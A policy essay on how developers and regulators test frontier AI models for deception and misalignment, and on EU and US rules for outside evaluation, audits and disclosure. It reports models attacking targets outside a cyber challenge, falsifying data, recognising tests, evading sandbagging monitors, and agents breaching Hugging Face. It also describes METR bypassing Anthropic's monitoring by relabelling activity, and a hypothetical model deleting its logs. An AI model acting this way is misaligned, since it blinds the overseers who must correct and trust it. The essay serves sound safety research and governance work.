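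Results from the UK's AI Security Institute show why that caveat matters. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra attacked nothing in OpenAI's honeypot test, which also used hard cyber problems and tempting targets, so a developer that had run only that test would have got a much more favourable impression of the model.

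The institute found no cases in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without prompting. Apollo Research tested for strategic deception in six simulated environments and found a little. In one, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them.

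Apollo's testing lasted three days. The Code's figure of 20 business days includes time to design tests and analyse results, and Apollo may have prepared some of its work beforehand. Even so, three days leaves little time to investigate why a model behaved strangely.

### When a model recognises the test

In 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, given this awareness and the short testing period.

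Rates were lower in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding, where Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of tasks and Sol's did in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned one, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that Astra's better results did not come only from recognising the test, though the remaining tasks may include some in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

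Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. The AI Security Institute could not tell how much Astra's attacks depended on it having noticed that the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only simulated targets, the results are less worrying. However, the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then acted outside their instructions.

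In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. They then tested the models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose, in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

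The researchers could not attribute all of this improvement to better values. They found that the more aware models were of being evaluated, the fewer covert actions they took. In an experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. A model's test results could therefore improve during training partly because the model was getting better at recognising tests.

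OpenAI now also measures "verbalized metagaming", its term for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations with a lot of this reasoning like evaluations whose questions were in the model's training data. By that standard, much of Apollo's evidence about Astra should carry little weight, and Apollo concluded roughly the same.

### Whether written reasoning still reveals deception

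Developers rely on a model's chain of thought to learn what its actions don't show. Monitoring software can detect that a model has deleted a database, but a poor result on a safety test looks much the same whether the model lacked the ability or underperformed deliberately. The chain of thought may show which it was.

OpenAI found that reasoning text had become a less reliable source of evidence with Astra. Astra's reasoning contained less information about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, mainly because it was shorter and left more out. Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. Among reasoning texts of similar, moderate length, it succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning text this well might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of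 it.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade monitors built to catch sandbagging. In some sabotage exercises, it also sometimes avoided triggering OpenAI's most urgent internal alerts. These abilities resemble those that OpenAI's framework lists under Tier 2 for loss of control.

More reassuringly, OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide the complex reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. Monitors with access to the model's actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. In the sabotage exercises, a highly sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught nearly all the sabotage. The remaining concern is harmful tasks that a model can complete without writing out any reasoning. Astra can do considerably more of these than earlier models.

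OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that most of these findings come from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI was still willing to release the model because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

This argument is partly circular. In its simulation of internal coding, OpenAI used Astra's chain of thought both to judge whether the model was misaligned and to measure its evaluation awareness. Fewer flags could mean that Astra behaved better, that its reasoning revealed less, or both. Tests that depend on a model's actions, such as the honeypot, have less of this weakness, and Astra did well on most of them too. The case for Astra would be stronger if OpenAI gave more weight to the action-based results and reported how many flags would remain without the reasoning text.

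OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It is looking into alternatives, including methods that examine a model's internal computations directly. Signatories have a reason to do this work because the Code lists reasoning text that represents a model's "inner workings" as one way to make an evaluation valid.

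### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company's broadest alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it was given or to take actions that were hard to reverse.

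Anthropic broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good way to look for deception because a model that can't succeed has to admit failure, cheat or falsely claim success.

The "low" rating depends on more than these scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment present across many situations. The report also argues that safeguards have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe if some misalignment has gone unnoticed.

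The report lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common. If true, these would weaken several parts of the argument. A model that was good at hiding its abilities could pass the capability tests, and the alignment tests would then be less informative too. Anthropic also acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that its tests don't cover.

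Anthropic had earlier rated the risk "very low". It raised the rating to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Opus 5.5 then got record scores on the behavioural audit, and Anthropic left the rating at "low". That seems right, because the incidents showed that models could do things that earlier testing had not led the company to expect, and a better score on a simulated audit doesn't fully resolve that concern.

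Anthropic also monitored real use of the earlier Claude Opus 5. It found occasional attempts to get around safety software or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access services illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses and seemed aimed at finishing the user's task. The monitoring found no sandbagging, but it might miss sandbagging that leaves few traces in a model's reasoning or actions.

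*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, raises the related objection that monitoring misses reasoning the model never writes down. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness and relied heavily on graders from the same family of models, which might share the tested model's assumptions. The critique argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions were more confident than its methods justified, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. The concern about graders may still apply, since Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

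By 11 November, Anthropic had released a newer model than Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that day in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Evaluators have to repeat much of this work every few weeks, which makes the Code's 20 business days a substantial demand.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times in situations where it could deceive someone, and it never does. If the runs are independent and the chance of deception in each is *p*, the chance of seeing no deception is (1 − *p*)^300. This is less than 5 per cent when *p* is higher than about 1 per cent, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*.

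Popular models handle enormous numbers of tasks, so even a 1 per cent rate of deception would allow about 10,000 deceptive acts over a million uses. The upper bound on this rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Deceptive acts this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | About 150 |
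| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 1 |

Apollo's tests of Astra included 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and the model falsified nothing. These results are reasonably consistent with any true rate from zero to about 150 falsifications per million similar tasks.

Reaching the last row of the table would take about three million clean runs. A developer could perhaps do that many with short automated tests, but it would be much harder with tasks that take hours and need an expert to judge the outcome.

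The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated thirty times each, and whether the model deceives depends entirely on the scenario. The developer then has only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of scenarios in which the model deceives is about 26 per cent, and repeating the same ten scenarios more often would not lower it.

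Evaluation awareness is a worse problem, because the bound applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in the test. A model might deceive people in 5 per cent of real tasks but recognise every test and behave honestly in it. It would pass all 300 runs, and the developer would report an upper bound of 1 per cent. Increasing the test to three million runs would lower the reported bound much further, but the model would still deceive people in 5 per cent of real tasks.

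If the model recognised only half the tests, about 150 of the 300 runs would still be informative, and the upper bound would double to about 2 per cent. But the developer would need to know how many tests the model had recognised. The developer can count the runs in which the model mentioned a test in its reasoning, but can't easily count those in which it recognised the test without mentioning it.

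### Whether a law can require a test that does not yet exist

The available tests can't prove that a model never deceives. If a law required that proof, developers would have to either keep their models off the market or claim more than they knew. If a legislature wants to keep the models off the market, it would be clearer to prohibit them.

The Code avoids this problem by requiring the best available techniques. According to its recitals, finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and the data do not yet allow a complete assessment of some risks. The duty can still be useful because it rules out tests that researchers already know to be weak, and it becomes stricter as science improves without anyone having to amend the text. If a university published a much better way to detect sandbagging next year, Signatories would have to consider using it.

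One objection is that the best available test may still be a bad one, so a company could comply fully and gain a reputation for safety that the evidence doesn't support. The AI Office may also find it difficult to decide what the state of the art is, because much of the relevant research comes from the companies it supervises. OpenAI, for instance, developed many of the tests it used on Astra.

This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it does not justify dropping the testing requirement. Although the tests did not settle whether Astra was aligned, without them OpenAI might not have discovered that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor, and the public would probably not have heard about it.

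How a developer must respond to inconclusive results matters more. Under the Code, a Signatory that searches for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The same approach would make sense when a model recognises a large share of its tests. The low rates of misbehaviour that Apollo found would then count neither for nor against Astra, and OpenAI would have to rely on other evidence or on tighter restrictions. The Code arguably requires this already, because a Signatory's safety margin must account for the limitations of its evaluations.

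California could adopt part of this approach without prescribing any test. It could require developers to report how often their models showed signs of recognising an evaluation, how long the testers had and what access they got. OpenAI has already published much of this information for Astra, so the requirement would mostly affect developers that disclose less.

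## Bringing in outside evaluators and auditors

A developer can bring in outside evaluators to test a model, for example by giving it a chance to sabotage code and watching what it does. It can also bring in auditors to check whether it followed its own rules. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test that the developer promised in its safety framework, an auditor could correctly report that the developer kept its promise, but it would take a good evaluator to notice that the result was wrong.

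The Code requires Signatories to use outside evaluators, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But some of the most detailed outside findings so far about how AI agents behave inside these companies have come from voluntary arrangements with METR.

### External evaluation under the Code

The companies' own policies leave them a lot of freedom over outside testing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

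Appendix 3.5 of the Code is firmer, requiring signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to the company's own testing. Kodama and Chen take this to apply to each new frontier model. According to a Future of Life Institute summary (2025), the evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

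The Code recommends, but does not require, that evaluators get at least 20 business days of access before release. A Signatory could allow less time and argue that it was adequate, and the AI Office would then have to judge whether it was.

One of the two exemptions covers models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A developer could claim it by mistake if the new model sandbagged its evaluations. The exemption still makes sense for minor updates, because four weeks of outside testing for every release would occupy most of the available evaluators.

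The second exemption applies if the company makes reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and fails. This could easily happen. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are large AI developers, wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. It also warned that the lack of technical standards leads evaluators to design studies inconsistently, so two qualified evaluators might reach different conclusions about the same model.

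The American state laws require less. In Illinois, for example, a large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

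The developer hires and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs.

The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

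Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Skadden says it covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the whole Act. DLA Piper says it covers only the section on safety frameworks. The clause that Charnock and colleagues quote refers to "the requirements of this Section", which seems to support DLA Piper's reading. On that reading, an auditor might never check whether the developer reported incidents on time.

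The auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, so small lapses may not count. Vague frameworks will be harder to audit because the auditor has to decide what a word like "appropriate" requires. Financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules for such judgments, but the first auditors of frontier developers will have to work out much of this themselves.

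*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and that people review about 50 of them after other software filters and summarises the flags. An auditor could check whether this process matches what Anthropic promised. To find out whether the records people don't review contain serious deception, someone would have to examine a sample of them and test the filter.

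### California's attempt to increase the supply

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 address the supply of outside evaluators and auditors. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a developer find an auditor, but the developer has to hire one only if another rule requires an audit, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act does.

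A larger supply of evaluators would still be useful, because it would make it harder for companies to claim the Code's exemption for those that can't find one. The two laws do not seem to have solved the problem, since Ziosi and her co-authors were still calling for stronger evaluation in California two months after the signing.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they were in February and March. It mainly examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally.

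METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent had exceeded its limits and how much it had tried to hide this. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Relying on incidents reduces the problem of models recognising a test, since many of the incidents happened during real work. But the incidents include only deception that someone noticed,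 so they may underrepresent the models that deceive best.

Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The most unusual part of the assessment tested whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company playing that agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. One flaw, which Charnock and colleagues describe, was that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid it entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems.

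The same exercise also gave some reassurance, because monitors able to read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors. That conclusion may be weaker now, because by September OpenAI had found that Astra's written reasoning contained less information about its misbehaviour than the previous model's did.

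METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Two months after the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's later investigation, one of their main motives was to understand how the test would score them. This fits METR's earlier description of agents that break rules to complete a task better than it fits the idea of agents seeking long-term power.

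The report also assessed whole companies, unlike most outside testing. An evaluator normally tests one model shortly before its public release and may never see a model that the developer keeps for its own engineers. METR argues that regular assessments of a company are much more promising than pre-release tests for addressing risks from misalignment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

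METR's next large assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. Faster development gives people less time to notice if a model tampers with its successor, and a dramatic acceleration would trigger the stricter requirements in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

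METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this very uncertain and thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. One main input was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

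METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported in the system card for a model called Haiku 5.5, because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

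METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Members of METR's team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The most serious limitation was Anthropic's right to redact non-public information, which it used to remove most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. For instance, they can see that METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

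### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to *embedded evaluators*. These are outsiders who get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, and who usually work in the developer's offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

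The METR researcher's three weeks at Anthropic were the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research carried out the second after the Hugging Face breach, working on site at OpenAI for six days. Anthropic has pledged an ongoing arrangement, which goes well beyond either of these.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic does not count towards that pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the work had begun "well before" the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the work a good illustration of why evaluators are useful, but did not name any embedded evaluators who had started work.

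Embedded evaluators could be especially useful for detecting deception because they could examine a model before training ends. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model learns to word its reasoning innocently. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might find nothing, while one with access to versions saved during training could look for signs that increase and then suddenly vanish, and examine what the model was training on at the time.

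An Anthropic experiment suggests this concern is realistic. Anthropic trained a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus" to be misaligned. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, even though the model was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Standard tests that can miss a problem the developer created on purpose may also miss one it does not know about.

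Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to assess alignment, internal monitoring and agents' permissions. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator already in place when an incident happened would know the systems and could start investigating sooner.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The Illinois rules on fees address the most obvious conflict of interest. But the developer still chooses its auditor, and an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to avoid a harsh report.

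METR avoids some of this pressure by refusing payment for its assessments. It relies on donations, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Access may matter more than money, because METR could not have written either of its large reports without the companies' cooperation, and a company that disliked the results could refuse to cooperate next time.

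There is some evidence that METR is willing to risk this. In May 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research did "not adequately" support its conclusion, partly because the analysis relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing. After this public criticism, Anthropic still gave METR access for 11 weeks starting that August, though other companies might react differently.

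An evaluator can test a model without an invitation after its release, as METR did with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But it then lacks the information about training and internal use that METR's reports on the American companies relied on.

The company's control over information can also limit a review. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR saw only some of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

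Outsiders usually can't force a company to act on a bad finding from a voluntary assessment. After METR's November report, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had announced only that it might soon cross it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

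Cotra may be wrong, since "dramatic" is open to interpretation and METR's own estimate was very uncertain. The weakness is that the company decides whether she is right, and it would take on more obligations if it agreed with her.

Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. Later, the most serious cases would go to a government body if the company had not dealt with them. In Illinois, audit reports will already go to state officials, who can at least ask why a developer ignored a recommendation.

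### Security and confidentiality

Developers worry that outsiders will leak valuable information. An evaluator in the office might overhear a conversation about an unreleased model, or learn how engineers solve a problem that competitors are still working on. A careless evaluator with deep access to a model could also give attackers a way to steal it or remove its safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on site can reduce the security risk. Remote evaluators often need login credentials that work over the internet, and attackers can steal them. On site, the company can provide the computers, log what evaluators do, keep them away from unrelated projects and check any material they want to take out. Banks, nuclear plants and drug manufacturers already admit inspectors under similar rules.

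Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. AI company employees can often move straight to a competitor, so an evaluator bound by such an agreement might pose less risk in this respect than they do.

Legal exposure is harder to avoid, because a court may later order the disclosure of what an evaluator writes down. Capital One, a bank, had to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the company about such a demand and ask the court for confidential treatment, but they can't guarantee secrecy. A developer that volunteers for assessment therefore takes on a risk that competitors avoid by not volunteering, which is a good argument for eventually requiring assessments of every large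 developer.

Some protections for developers would undermine the assessment. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes. The company could then withdraw after learning of a damaging result. A contract with such a clause should at least let the evaluator announce that the company withdrew.

Evaluators' time is also limited. Continuous assessments at several companies would need many more people than the two short pilots did, and the same few organisations also test models before release. Shared contracts and methods would save some time. Without more evaluators, a developer might get good scrutiny of its internal systems but less testing of the model it is about to sell.

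The dispute over redactions is the hardest to settle. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, but a company could use it to hide almost any embarrassing fact about how it builds models.

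Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. METR told readers how much was missing, but readers still could not examine the evidence. A government body could examine it if the developer had to provide the full version in confidence. Pistillo and colleagues already suggest that companies report directly to the government on how much of their research they hand over to AI agents. Sending unredacted evaluations the same way would let someone other than the company check METR's reasoning without publishing the roadmap that McCandlish fears.

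## Telling regulators and the public what was found

When a Signatory releases a new model in the EU, it must give the AI Office an unredacted account of the model's risks. The public gets a summary at most. In California, the developer publishes the main document about a release on its website. It also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

### The Model Report

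Commitment 7 of the European Commission's Code requires a Model Report for each new model, although one report can cover several closely related models. The report describes how the company trained the model, what the model can do and tends to do, and how the company has used it, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models. The AI Office should therefore learn if a company is using a model that sometimes deceives people to test that model's successor.

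The company must explain how it intends the model to behave, including which instructions take priority, and supply the system prompt. A regulator judging deception needs this information to tell whether the model departed from its developer's intentions.

In the central part of the report, the company argues in detail that the remaining risks are acceptable. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which this argument would fail. For instance, it might argue that its monitoring would catch sabotage, and add that this would no longer hold if the model learned to evade the monitor. If that happens, the company has to update the report.

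Signatories must also supply all test results relevant to systemic risk, explain how they ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one. The AI Office can ask for more. It could use the samples to discover, for example, that a grader had counted an evasive answer as honest.

Some of the information a Signatory must report is unflattering, such as the limits of its safeguards. The Code gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. The Signatory must also report changes that affect how well safeguards work in general, such as reasoning text becoming harder for people to read. OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contained less information about its misbehaviour seems to be the kind of finding this provision is meant to cover.

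The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, as long as the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification and the wider changes, but it need not contain the test results. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence that it is safe enough.

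After release, a Signatory updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the report's justification. A near miss involving a similar model can be enough. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for most updates, but if the company's own deliberate change to the model requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The company then gives the AI Office access within five business days of approving the new version.

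A company's most capable models also need an updated report every six months, unless the company will release a more capable model within a month. Developers that release models every few weeks may rarely have to provide a six-month update, though most of their new models will need their own reports.

The public has a much weaker claim to this information. Under Commitment 10, Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, but Signatories can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as at least similarly safe to an earlier one.

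The Code doesn't settle when publication is "necessary". A better reading is that publication helps assess the risk, because outside researchers often find flaws that a regulator misses. A company could still claim that publication would add nothing because the AI Office already has the full report.

Companies that build products on a model have a separate right to request information about its capabilities and limitations. Signatories must normally answer these requests within 14 days, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the text. For example, a company planning to use an agent for its accounts could ask whether the agent tends to misreport its work. The developer can still protect its trade secrets.

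### Transparency reports in the American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took to follow their safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

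SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach" and does not prescribe particular standards for disclosures, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from just before the bill became law. OpenAI's long system card for Astra and a two-page summary of the same tests could therefore both comply.

The ban on false statements partly makes up for this. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. These bans cover blog posts and interviews as well as official reports. If a company said that software monitored all its internal agents when it monitored only half, the company could be violating the ban even if its transparency report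 was accurate.

When legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections, they added an exemption for statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, according to the committee. Managers who sincerely believed the result of a deception test would still struggle to show that relying on it was reasonable if their company's own researchers had warned that the test was useless.

Omissions are harder to police. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements, which can include selective summaries. Suppose OpenAI had published the low rates of misbehaviour that Apollo found in Astra without mentioning that the model often wrote that it might be in a test. The rates would have been accurate, but readers would have drawn a stronger conclusion than Apollo did, and a court might well call the summary misleading. The ban would be harder to enforce against a company that said nothing about the tests.

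SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. They don't have to send the original to the state, so nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary.

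New York requires the same transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says Illinois requires large developers to cover the same four subjects. The Illinois start date is disputed. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives it as 1 January 2028, a year later than the Act's text suggests.

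The states differ more on the confidential summaries about internal use. Large developers in all three states send them every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's new AI office to agree to the change. Illinois also requires its agency's agreement, according to Morrison Foerster.

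| Regime | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Full Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; redactions only if national security law requires them | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| California, at release | No separate document | Transparency report, with redactions explained where possible |
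| California, internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Nothing |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same internal-use summaries, but the state must agree to another schedule | The same transparency report |
| Illinois | The same internal-use summaries, but the state must agree to another schedule; audit reports from 2028 | The same transparency report; redacted audit reports from 2028 |

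### An example: a model that deletes its logs

Alder, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, has signed the Code. In April 2027 it gives a new model 2,000 coding tasks designed to tempt it into breaking rules. In 14 of them, the model does something it was told not to do, then deletes the log entries that recorded it. Alder builds a monitor that catches 12 of the 14 cases. Alder's engineers start using the model on 12 April, and the company releases it on Monday 21 June.

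The Model Report to the AI Office must include the test, the result and Alder's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The five random samples the Code requires have only about a 3.5 per cent chance of including any of the 14 cases. But the Code also requires any record that materially informs the understanding of a risk, so Alder should attach examples of the deletions. It should also disclose that its monitor missed two cases. If Alder uses the full extension, the AI Office could receive the test results as late as 12 July.

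If Alder accepts that a public summary is necessary, it must describe the results at a high level. Alder might write that the model "occasionally reduced the visibility of its actions" and that monitoring lowers the risk. It could leave out how the monitor works. European readers would not learn that the model had deleted logs, or how often.

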